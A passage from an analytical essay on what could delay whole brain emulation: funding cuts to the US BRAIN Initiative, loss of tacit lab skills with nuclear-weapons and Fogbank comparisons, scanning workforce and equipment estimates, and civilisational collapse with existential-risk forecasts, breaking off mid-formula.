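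Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises*, examined government spending on research in 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. On average, spending rose and fell with the economy, mostly because of changes in funding for government laboratories and universities, where much of brain mapping takes place. In recessions, however, this link disappeared, and the leading countries in innovation increased their spending.

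This is fairly reassuring for emulation because most large mapping projects are in rich countries with strong research systems. An ordinary recession might hurt small private laboratories while governments held their own spending steady or raised it. But the averages don't rule out a deep cut to one small programme within a stable national total, and the United States recently made such a cut without a recession.

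### The BRAIN Initiative since 2023

The BRAIN Initiative, launched in 2013, is the NIH programme for developing new tools to study the brain. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* describes two sources of funding. Congress sets a base amount each year in the budgets of ten NIH institutes. It also provided a supplement through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed a different amount in advance for each year up to 2026. The table shows both in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Each US fiscal year begins the previous October.

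| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | +10% |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | −41% |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | −20% |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | +34% |

The figures for 2026 are from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a notice by the Society for Neuroscience.

In 2023, when the programme's budget was at its largest, its temporary supplement rose by $298 million, as scheduled, and Congress cut its permanent base funding by $238 million. When the supplement then shrank, also as scheduled, Congress did not restore the base, and within two years the programme had lost more than half its budget.

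The rest of NIH escaped a cut of this size. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress mostly kept NIH at its 2024 funding level in 2025, with the main exception of a $280 million reduction for precision medicine and brain research. NIH had about $47 billion to spend that year, so the reduction is hardly noticeable in the total.

The increase in 2026 came almost entirely from the last scheduled Cures Act supplement. Without it, the 2027 budget would fall to about $234 million, roughly a third of the 2023 total, unless Congress raised the base. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million, which would return the base to its 2022 level. In June 2026 the Clinical Research Forum reported that a House bill would add $100 million to NIH as a whole, and that the Senate had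 not started its version. Even if all of that money went to the BRAIN Initiative, it would replace only about half of the lost supplement.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much these cuts delayed progress. From 2024 to 2026 the programme received $1.15 billion, equal to 1.7 years of funding at the 2023 rate. If progress is proportional to funding, the programme lost 1.3 years of progress over those three years. With an elasticity of 0.3, it lost about half a year. Both figures are probably too high for emulation as a whole, since 2023 was an exceptional year and other funders continued to pay. But at $234 million a year, the programme would lose about another eight months each year if progress is proportional to funding.

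NIH has also begun to pay for some multi-year grants up front. Paying for five years of a project at once protects it better from later cuts, but the same money would otherwise have covered the first year of five projects. As a result, a laboratory applying for its first grant could be turned down even when the total budget rises. Applicants have also had less time to prepare. According to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), teams of three to six investigators had 38 days to apply for a new grant of about $1 million a year.

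### The programme to map whole brains

BRAIN CONNECTS, the $150 million programme with 11 projects mentioned earlier, is the part of the BRAIN Initiative closest to emulation. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales* describes it as developing the capacity to make wiring diagrams of entire brains. It may be the nearest thing yet to a start on the industrial scanning effort in Sandberg's model, so a long interruption could delay both scanning and neuroscience.

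In spring 2025, the Trump administration cancelled two federal grants to Harvard that supported an attempt to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times as much as anyone had mapped at that resolution. The teams also planned to measure how fast a single microscope could work and use the result to estimate the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Ila Fiete, an investigator on the project, called the project "a technical proof of principle".

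The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* explains that the administration cancelled the funding to punish Harvard for what it called a failure to confront racial discrimination and antisemitism on campus. The cancellation was unrelated to the quality of the science, and it also put the project at risk for collaborators at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google.

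The interruption was short. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that more than $2.6 billion in cuts to Harvard's research grants were illegal retaliation and ordered the government to reverse them (PBS, *Judge reverses Trump administration's cuts of billions in research funding to Harvard*, 2025). That month HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending records, listed the main mapping grant as ongoing until August 2028, with $21.5 million committed so far. ConductScience, which draws on NIH records, lists 2025 awards of $3.7 million and $1.1 million for the two projects. The government has appealed against the ruling (Shaw, *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*).

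A gap of several months can hardly change a forecast for the 2040s much, though it may have set the teams back by more than those months. Federal grants pay most of the salaries of Harvard's researchers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025), so a cancelled grant soon makes it hard to keep staff. Harvard Chan School's *After some federal grants reinstated, researchers struggle to restart projects* reports that after another court restored nearly 900 other NIH grants in 2025, researchers described confusion and delays in restarting their work.

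The administration also tried to limit what NIH pays for buildings, equipment and other shared costs. In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap these overhead payments at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. At a university with a rate of 60 percent, a grant with $1 million in direct costs would have brought $150,000 for overheads instead of $600,000. That would have been a serious loss for work that relies on expensive microscopes and data storage. Courts blocked the cap, and in 2026 the government decided not to appeal further, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

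BRAIN CONNECTS itself has continued. NIH made a new $4.3 million award to a Seattle team in August 2025, according to HigherGov, and has since reissued a call for scalable mapping technologies, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a university notice of the call, describes the programme as an anticipated ten-year effort. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, says the call emphasises humans, other primates and mice. NIH names the programme among the large projects it most wants to sustain.

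The source of the money is a greater concern. HigherGov lists the Harvard and Seattle awards under the Cures Act programme, whose funding ended in September 2026. Money that NIH has already committed should be safe, but new awards will probably have to come out of the base budget. To protect BRAIN CONNECTS at $234 million a year, NIH would have to cut other brain research more deeply, including some of the neuroscience that an emulation also needs.

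### Whether private money could replace it

Recessions and budget cuts may not matter much yet, because the next step is cheap. Schons estimates that emulating a fly or a larval fish would cost about $100 million over three to eight years, or between $12 million and $33 million a year. That is 3 to 8 percent of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget, and a single very rich donor could afford it. Private organisations are already involved. Google and Janelia, which belongs to the privately endowed Howard Hughes Medical Institute, are two of the three partners in *Fish Fire&Wire*.

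Donors could rescue a fly or fish project that a government had dropped for political reasons. A financial crisis would be more dangerous because it would also reduce the donors' wealth, much as the Depression ruined the people who had backed independent inventors. A project that relied on one or two donors might then lose all its funding at once.

Private money runs short quickly when the gap is larger, as Harvard's response to the 2025 cuts shows. The university committed $250 million to affected research, about 8 percent of the $3.2 billion in grants and contracts that the federal government had cancelled or frozen. It told researchers to spend most of their other outside funds first, and offered to cover up to 80 percent of lost grant money until June 2026. The Transmitter reported that Sebastian Seung, a leader of the mapping project, expected any such help to be temporary.

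Some private funders do not see themselves as a substitute for government. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo 2026), by the head of the Dana Foundation, argues for sustained federal investment. She has worked with the BRAIN Initiative for more than a decade and might be expected to support it, but her foundation is the kind of donor that would have to make up for federal cuts.

A mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, ten times as much as the fly or fish. A few donors or a rich foundation could still pay for it over ten years, though the project would have no product to sell. If a human emulation cost $30 billion, which is within Schons's "tens of billions", spreading it over 15 years would require $2 billion a year. That is nearly five times the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget but only about 4 percent of NIH's. The US government could afford this without much difficulty if Congress wanted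 to, but few donors could.

Large technology companies could also raise such sums, as their spending on AI shows. Sandberg and Bostrom expected companies to become interested once researchers had demonstrated the key technologies and could show a plausible route to profit. The potential profit is enormous, because a company could copy a working human emulation as many times as it had computers to run it. However, many of the best maps and methods are free for anyone to use. This speeds up research but makes it harder for an early investor to keep competitors out. A company might still own its scans, its specialised equipment or the finished emulation.

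A successful mouse emulation would probably do more than anything else to persuade investors. Public money may therefore matter most just before one exists, when the work is too expensive for most donors and too speculative for most companies. If a government abandoned mouse mapping in a recession, human emulation would have to wait until public funding returned or a company decided to invest before a mouse emulation had succeeded.

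## Losing the people, the skills and the equipment

A field can regress even if all its papers survive, because it also needs instruments and people who know how to do the work. Brain emulation is unusually vulnerable to such losses because so few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when it includes everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

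If five laboratories with 20 people each closed and their staff took jobs elsewhere, the field would lose at least a fifth of its direct workforce, and some tasks would lose much more. Only a few facilities in the world own several of the fast electron microscopes that large maps require, so closing one or two facilities could remove a large share of the imaging capacity. The teams that write tracing software would then have fewer new images to work on, and modellers would wait longer for maps.

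Sandberg and Bostrom warned of a feedback in which slow progress in one area reduces demand and funding for the others. They added that research may drift towards questions that do not lead to emulation. People who trace neurons can also take jobs tracing tumours in medical scans, and may not return to neuroscience.

The damage could be smaller because, according to the same roadmap, few of the capabilities have to be complete before work on another can begin. Modellers could, for example, keep modelling the fly brain for years after mouse imaging had stopped. Closing the few groups whose brain maps everyone else uses would do the most harm.

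### Skills that nobody has written down

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and then store or copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. People mostly pass it on by working together.

Preparing a brain for mapping takes a good deal of skill. Technicians pump fixative through the blood vessels, remove the brain, cut it into slabs, stain the slabs with heavy metals, embed them in resin and shave off thin sections for the microscope. A written protocol can give the chemicals, temperatures and times, but it is less help in recognising a knife that has begun to dull or a slab that the stain has not fully penetrated. Sections cut by hand float on water, and experienced operators judge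 their thickness partly from their colour, which is silvery at around 70 nanometres and golden when the section is too thick.

Even small lapses matter, because each lost or torn section makes it harder to follow every neuron that crosses it. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if the sections are 20 nanometres thick. Laboratories will also need more skill as they move to bigger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that laboratories now routinely handle slabs one millimetre thick, but that cutting them smoothly gets harder as brain size increases.

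*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts how the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but have not, such as which supplier's resin tends to cure badly. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as picking up a floating section without folding it. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a community, and in connectomics it would include a sense of which flaws in a map other researchers tolerate. Better notes would preserve relational knowledge and a machine might replace somatic skill, but collective knowledge is hard to keep after the community is gone.

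### The case of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a useful test of whether a technology's skills can be lost, because the physics is well known and governments have spent heavily on preserving everything else needed to build them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that design depends on tacit knowledge. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and building one again would partly mean reinventing it.

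Their evidence comes from interviews with American designers and from the history of weapons programmes. It also appears in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. A newcomer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that knowing which approximations to trust still took judgement. One had tried to put that judgement into a classified textbook and given up.

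The best historical case is the Soviet copy of the American plutonium bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the bomb, and they decided to copy it. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. According to the project's leader, they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. But they also spent much of that time building an atomic industry from nothing, so a lack of skill explains only part of the four years.

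Other evidence points the opposite way. MacKenzie concedes that the first tests of every later national programme seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were local. He also notes that some of the designers were campaigning against a test ban and had reasons to present themselves as irreplaceable. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to build it, and MacKenzie's interviewees said that much of the tacit skill lay in manufacturing.

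Brain mapping is closer to the manufacturing than to the design. If recreating a skill takes about as long as creating it did, a method's age is a rough upper limit on the time needed to recover it. Expansion microscopy dates from 2015, and in 2025 a team used a version called LICONN to trace neurons densely in small pieces of mouse brain. If everyone who can do this were lost, recreating the skill would therefore take about ten years, and probably less, since the papers would survive and the microscopes might too.

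### Fogbank

The United States had trouble making Fogbank again because it had lost the skill. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled everything but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began planning to make more. By then almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and they had kept few records, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

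The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos journal, reports that engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from what records there were. In March 2007 they found that their final batches were faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix the problem in time. The modern process had removed an impurity that the old process left in the material, and that impurity turned out to be essential. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so even a thorough interview before they retired would not have revealed it.

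The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and the trouble cost $69 million. Only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems, though people often quote the whole sum as the cost of forgetting how to make Fogbank. Another $23 million paid for developing a substitute, and $24 million kept an assembly plant on standby. GAO mostly blamed management, because the NNSA had opened the new factory a year late and underused the pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, also argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The NNSA has since said that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

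The Fogbank case suggests that a rich state with a clear goal can recover a lost process in less than a decade. The NNSA could tell that a batch was bad, but an emulation project would have no finished product to compare its results with. A team that had lost a staining technique might find out only after imaging a whole brain.

### When scientists leave

Cases like these show that skills can disappear, but not how much research a field loses when each person leaves. Two episodes can be used to estimate this loss, because politics rather than performance decided who left.

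From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from universities. Some departments lost many people and others none. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study how the dismissals affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria until 1980, and compared this with the effect of Allied bombing of their buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. Losing star scientists did the most damage, because they attract other good scientists.

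His earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), is more comforting. It found that scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive after losing colleagues in their department, even eminent ones, although the departments shrank and hired less well.

The second episode followed the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, when state funding for research collapsed. The financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of about $500, many times a typical monthly salary, to more than 28,000 scientists. To qualify, scientists needed enough recent publications. Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) compared scientists just above the threshold with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Among these scientists, the grants more than doubled publications and made people more likely to stay in research, and the effects lasted well after the money ran out.

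Waldinger's results apply to emulation only in part. Many of the dismissed Germans went on working in Britain or the United States, so the world lost less than Germany did. The date of the first emulation depends on the whole world's progress, and a connectomics group that moved from Boston to Zurich might lose only a year or two to disruption. Losing people from the field altogether matters much more. A German physics department could also, at least in principle, hire from a large pool of trained physicists, while very few people can section an entire mouse brain. The finding that colleagues carried on as before may not hold for emulation either, because the members of a mapping team can't work alone as mathematicians can.

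Ganguli's study is the more encouraging one for a small field. Paying all 500 people in the field $200,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of emulating a fly, so a few donors could keep the field together through several bad years. The offer would have to be competitive, though, because somebody who writes neuron-tracing software can usually get a job in AI, whereas Soviet scientists in 1993 had few well-paid alternatives.

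### Sixteen thousand microscopes

The field is also far too small today to scan a human brain. The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in a year would take roughly 900,000 such microscopes. A faster design called ExA-SPIM records 56 times as many points per second, which would reduce the number to about 16,000.

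No existing microscope can do this, because ExA-SPIM is too coarse to trace every neuron. The figure holds only if engineers combine its speed with LICONN's resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the present version costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 machines at that price would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. They also estimate that neuroscientists worldwide use between a few hundred and a few thousand two-photon microscopes, a standard instrument. A single scan would need several times as many machines. Electron microscopes would be far more demanding. Twenty of the fastest kind would take four years to image a mouse brain, and at the same speed one microscope would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain.

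A similar calculation gives the number of staff needed. A human brain cut into one-millimetre cubes makes 1.2 million blocks. If each block needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, depending on how many rounds of staining it gets, the total is 1.8 to 3 million hours, or a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. That is two to four times the number who work directly on emulation today.

Much of the handling would be routine, but somebody has to train the people who do it. Suppose that every skilled worker can train one newcomer in three years. The skilled workforce then doubles every three years and could grow from 250 to 2,000 in nine. If closures first cut it to 125, the same growth would take 12 years. In general, reducing the workforce to 1/k of its size costs

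training time × log₂ k

years, which is about ten years for a cut of nine-tenths. With the five years that weapons designers needed to become useful, it would be nearly 17. The formula has no answer for a field that has lost everyone, because nobody is left to do the training.

A project could use fewer people and machines by working more slowly. Over ten years, 1,600 microscopes and 100 to 200 staff would be enough. But the project would then be exposed to disruption for ten years instead of one. If the chance of disruption were 1 percent a year, the chance of an interruption during the scan would rise from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. Half-finished samples may also deteriorate. Tissue in resin lasts for years, but gels swollen with water are fragile.

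### Suppliers

Equipment and skills tend to decay together. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions that disintegrates as its links break. A brain-mapping laboratory is a much smaller network of this kind, and many of its links are to outside companies.

Electron microscopy depends heavily on Zeiss, the German optics firm that built the pioneering 61-beam microscopes and their 91-beam successors. One machine can cost up to $10 million to set up and about as much again to maintain over three to five years, so a laboratory that lost its grant could own a microscope it couldn't afford to run. Zeiss also makes the mirrors for the lithography machines of ASML, a Dutch company that has long been the only seller of the type used for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines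 to make most such chips, and three firms make most of the world's memory. A war that cut off a few of these companies would disrupt both scanning and computing in the same year.

A break in chip supply might cause no delay, because existing chips would keep working for years and computing is probably not the bottleneck anyway. Chemicals would run out much sooner. Staining for electron microscopy uses osmium, a rare by-product of refining platinum and nickel. Expansion microscopy relies on gel ingredients and antibodies, and E11 Bio's method of colouring neurons also needs engineered viruses to deliver 18 different proteins. Many of these supplies need cold storage, and replacements don't always behave the same. One weapons engineer whom MacKenzie quotes complained that "equivalent materials are never exactly equivalent".

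Expansion microscopy reduces the dependence on rare machines. LICONN used an ordinary confocal microscope, a type that several manufacturers sell and thousands of laboratories own. If the method works on whole brains, losing any one microscope supplier would matter much less than it does now.

### Keeping the images

A finished scan would still have to be stored and maintained. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the roughly 16 exabytes of compressed images from a human brain would cost $3.8 billion a year. Buying the drives would be far cheaper, perhaps several hundred million dollars, but the owner would have to replace them about every five years as they wore out. Zanichelli and colleagues would also allow two to three times the space for backups.

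A laboratory that loses its images may be unable to scan the brain again, because some electron microscopes shave or burn away each layer of tissue to expose the next. Laboratories that collect their sections on tape or silicon wafers can image them again if somebody has stored them properly.

The wiring map that software extracts from the images is far smaller, perhaps a few petabytes, and would cost less than $1 million a year to store, so an owner short of money could keep the map and delete the images. But nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect the raw images from early scans to remain essential. The owner of a mouse brain scan wouldn't face this choice, because the compressed images would fit into about eight petabytes, which cost roughly $2 million a year to keep in the cloud. Many institutions could afford a second copy.

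### Other ways to keep the know-how

Much of this loss may be avoidable. Connectomics laboratories share more of their work than weapons laboratories ever could, and anyone can download the fly maps. Recordings of brain activity are harder to obtain and reuse. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that they assume less than 5 percent of existing data is public, and much of what is public lacks the notes that another laboratory would need to use it. In DANDI, a major archive, the ten largest datasets hold more than 94 percent of the recorded neuron-hours, which at least makes the most valuable part easy to copy. But stored data preserve only what a field has found, not the skills to make new kinds of measurement that modellers may need.

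Published protocols are more useful when many people can follow them. The whole expansion procedure takes four to five days and needs no special equipment beyond a confocal microscope, so a student can fail and try again within a week. This probably protects the skill better than any archive, because dozens of laboratories can practise it at once. Laboratories can afford far fewer mistakes with electron microscopy, which costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour.

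Automation can take over some of the handwork. The GridTape system already collects sections and feeds them into the microscope, and software can now align images so well that in some datasets only 0.06 percent of neighbouring pairs are truly out of place. Protein tags like E11 Bio's would make losing a section much less serious, because software could match a neuron's pieces across the gap. But skilled people still have to repair and adjust the machines. According to MacKenzie, weapons plants continued to rely on skilled machinists after they adopted computer-controlled tools.

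AI might also help pass on what experts know. In fusion research, too, a few key people hold much of the unwritten experience, and a repeated mistake can delay a new device by months or years. *Accelerating the Fusion Workforce* (2025) recommends that these experts teach others directly and help turn what they know into learning materials, with AI tools for searching the materials and finding the right expert to ask. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes an AI system that would draw out such knowledge inside organisations and pass it to whoever needs it. It argues that most know-how stays unshared because people are too busy to explain it or rarely talk informally, not because they are hiding it. An AI interviewer that is always available could help with both problems, and a camera over the bench could record steps that the technician would not think to mention.

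Such a system has to be in place before the layoffs, since it cannot question people who have already left. It would also have missed the Fogbank impurity, because nobody knew about it. AI could still have shortened the search by comparing old records with new batches and suggesting which differences to test. Those tests would have needed a working plant, and similar tests on brain tissue would need a laboratory with microscopes, fresh reagents and someone to run it.

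## Collapse and recovery

Restoring a lost technique requires a working laboratory, and a deep enough collapse would leave nobody with one. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) defines societal collapse as a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. States have lasted 326 years on average, and most ended without such a breakdown. The effect of a collapse on emulation would depend on how much of the world lost its industry and whether anyone rebuilt it.

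### Three depths of collapse

Research on emulation could stop in one region and continue elsewhere. If industry failed worldwide, research would stop everywhere, but it could resume once people had rebuilt industry. It would never resume if humanity died out or lived on indefinitely without industry. Only these last two outcomes would be enough by themselves to prevent emulation.

The fall of the western Roman Empire was a regional collapse. Kemp writes that a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins and bathhouses, and at sixty been living in a country with no large towns and no currency. The eastern half of the empire, with its capital at Constantinople, lasted another thousand years. Brain mapping could also survive the loss of one region, but so few people do it, in so few places, that its survival would depend heavily on which region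 was lost.

Suppose half of the field's skilled workers live in the region and none escape. If training a newcomer takes three years, then by the doubling rule that applied to laboratory closures, the rest of the world needs three years to replace them, or seven if four-fifths live there. Replacing suppliers would probably take longer, especially if the region were East Asia, with its chip factories, or Europe, with ASML and Zeiss. But some researchers and engineers would escape and continue their work abroad. A delay of ten or twenty years seems a fair guess, though it would be shorter if the region had little to do with the bottleneck.

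*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong et al., 2019) outlines what could follow a worldwide catastrophe. Survivors might keep farming but lose industry, or lose both and live by hunting and gathering. In either state they could recover, stay as they were, or die out in a later disaster. People who had lost farming would have to regain it before industry, because industrial workers need surplus food. A civilisation that had recovered its industry could then undergo what the paper calls technological transformation, with mind uploading as one example.

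Suppose industry fails worldwide in 2050, when emulation is ten years away, and people take 300 years to regain the technology of 2050. Emulation would then arrive in 2360 at the earliest. Recovery would take 30 times as long as the remaining work, so the arrival date would hardly depend on which capability was the bottleneck before the collapse.

Baum and colleagues accept an earlier argument that even a chain of disasters would probably leave some people alive, unless there was a single decisive event. But the survivors would need to be within reach of enough other people to sustain a population. Estimates of the smallest viable human population range from 150 to 40,000. A group near the minimum could last for generations on a remote island and still die out from disease or infighting.

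Permanent stagnation would be hard to recognise, because even after 5,000 years of farming without industry, nobody could tell whether industry would ever return. If it returned in the year 50,000, the collapse would still count as a delay under the definition used here, even though the people who completed whole brain emulation would probably share no language or institution with those who began work on it.

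### How likely such events are

The largest attempt to forecast such events was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but it didn't.

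*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 percent and 1 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the worst outcomes. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he sees a one in six chance, over 100 years, of extinction or another existential catastrophe, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His figures are personal judgements, meant to show "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change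 was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

In a newer survey, from May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts answered the tournament's question about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median forecast of a 15 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030.

The table converts each estimate into a constant hazard rate and uses it to calculate the chance that the event happens between 2026 and 2064, Sandberg's median date for emulation. A constant rate fits the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters fairly well, since their answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all imply a risk of between 0.10 and 0.14 percent a year.

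| Who | Event | Estimate | Rate per year | Chance by 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% | 4.5% |
| 2026 panel, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years | 15% by 2100 | 0.22% | 8% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18% | 7% |
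| Tournament experts | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The figures differ partly because Ord includes collapses that people survive but never recover from, which the tournament's extinction question left out. Disagreement about the risk from AI explains much of the remaining difference. The tournament's experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12 percent by 2100, while the superforecasters put it at about 2 percent. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow.

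Results so far do not settle which group to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk, though someone can misjudge how fast a technology will improve and still be right about its dangers.

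None of these estimates is for the loss of industry itself. Research might survive the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, or even greater losses. In a draft on recovery from collapse, Luisa Rodriguez notes that the Black Death killed between 23 and 60 percent of Europeans, and that some historians argue it left the survivors richer. The chance that industry fails worldwide should therefore lie between each group's figures for extinction and catastrophe. By 2064, that means 3 to 10 percent for the experts and 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the superforecasters. This range fits disasters caused by AI poorly, because they might kill many people but leave factories and data centres running.

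### Cahokia and Rome

Kemp opens his history with the collapses of Cahokia and Rome, of which only Rome recovered. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids beside the Mississippi, grew to 10,000–15,000 people between 1050 and 1100. Within a few decades people began to leave. The population halved in fifty years, and just over a century later the city and a wide area around it were empty, and nobody ever rebuilt the city. Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but people went on living there, and it now has 2.8 million.

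How long Europe took to recover from the fall of Rome depends on what one counts. Roman law and the Latin language never disappeared, but Rodriguez writes that people mostly lost the skill of building in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing for anyone to study. That is almost 1,350 years after 476, the usual date for the end of the western empire. After a collapse, connectomics would leave much less to copy than a building does, since most of its products are files.

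Neither city is a good guide to how an industrial society would fare. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, a 2025 interview, he says that elites fighting to keep power now have nuclear weapons instead of swords and muskets, and that most people depend on global infrastructure, whereas the subjects of past empires could go back to farming or foraging. He also says today's threats are worse than past ones. His publisher, Penguin Random House, says the book shows that a modern collapse would probably be long-lasting.

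Survivors of a modern collapse would have other advantages. Medieval builders had no printed manual for Roman concrete, whereas the world now has 2.6 million libraries. The 1,350 years may also be due more to the slow progress of all technology before 1800 than to the damage done by Rome's fall. No past collapse destroyed an industrial economy or reached every continent, so there is no historical example of the recovery that emulation would need.

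### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

Baum and colleagues think people would very probably keep farming or return to it. They are much less sure about industry. If farming survives but industry does not, they tentatively judge that industry is about as likely to recover as to be lost permanently.

The main argument that a collapsed civilisation might not industrialise again is that industry arose independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. China, Greece, India and Rome had learned elites and large trading networks but never industrialised on their own. Some historians explain the British case by high wages combined with cheap energy and capital, others by the scientific revolution and British institutions. If all of these were needed, the combination may be rare. The time available for recovery might also be short. Over the past million years, warm periods have occurred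 roughly every 100,000 years and lasted around 15,000, and perhaps only one in three has had a climate stable enough for farming.

Rodriguez, by contrast, puts the odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent. She first estimates how long industry would take to appear if history ran again from the beginning of agriculture, treating its appearance as a random event with a constant chance per year. The average wait is about 10,000 years if British industrialisation came at a typical time, and about 90,000 years if industry would have come that early in only one history out of ten. She then adjusts for how the survivors' situation would differ from that of the first farmers.

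| What would differ the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Usable ruins, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing by the combined effect gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was lucky. In the earlier example, where industry fails in 2050, ten years before emulation is due, the shorter range would put emulation between 2160 and 5760.

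Her last step is to ask whether people would survive that long. If recovery takes W years on average and the risk of extinction is e per year, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + eW)

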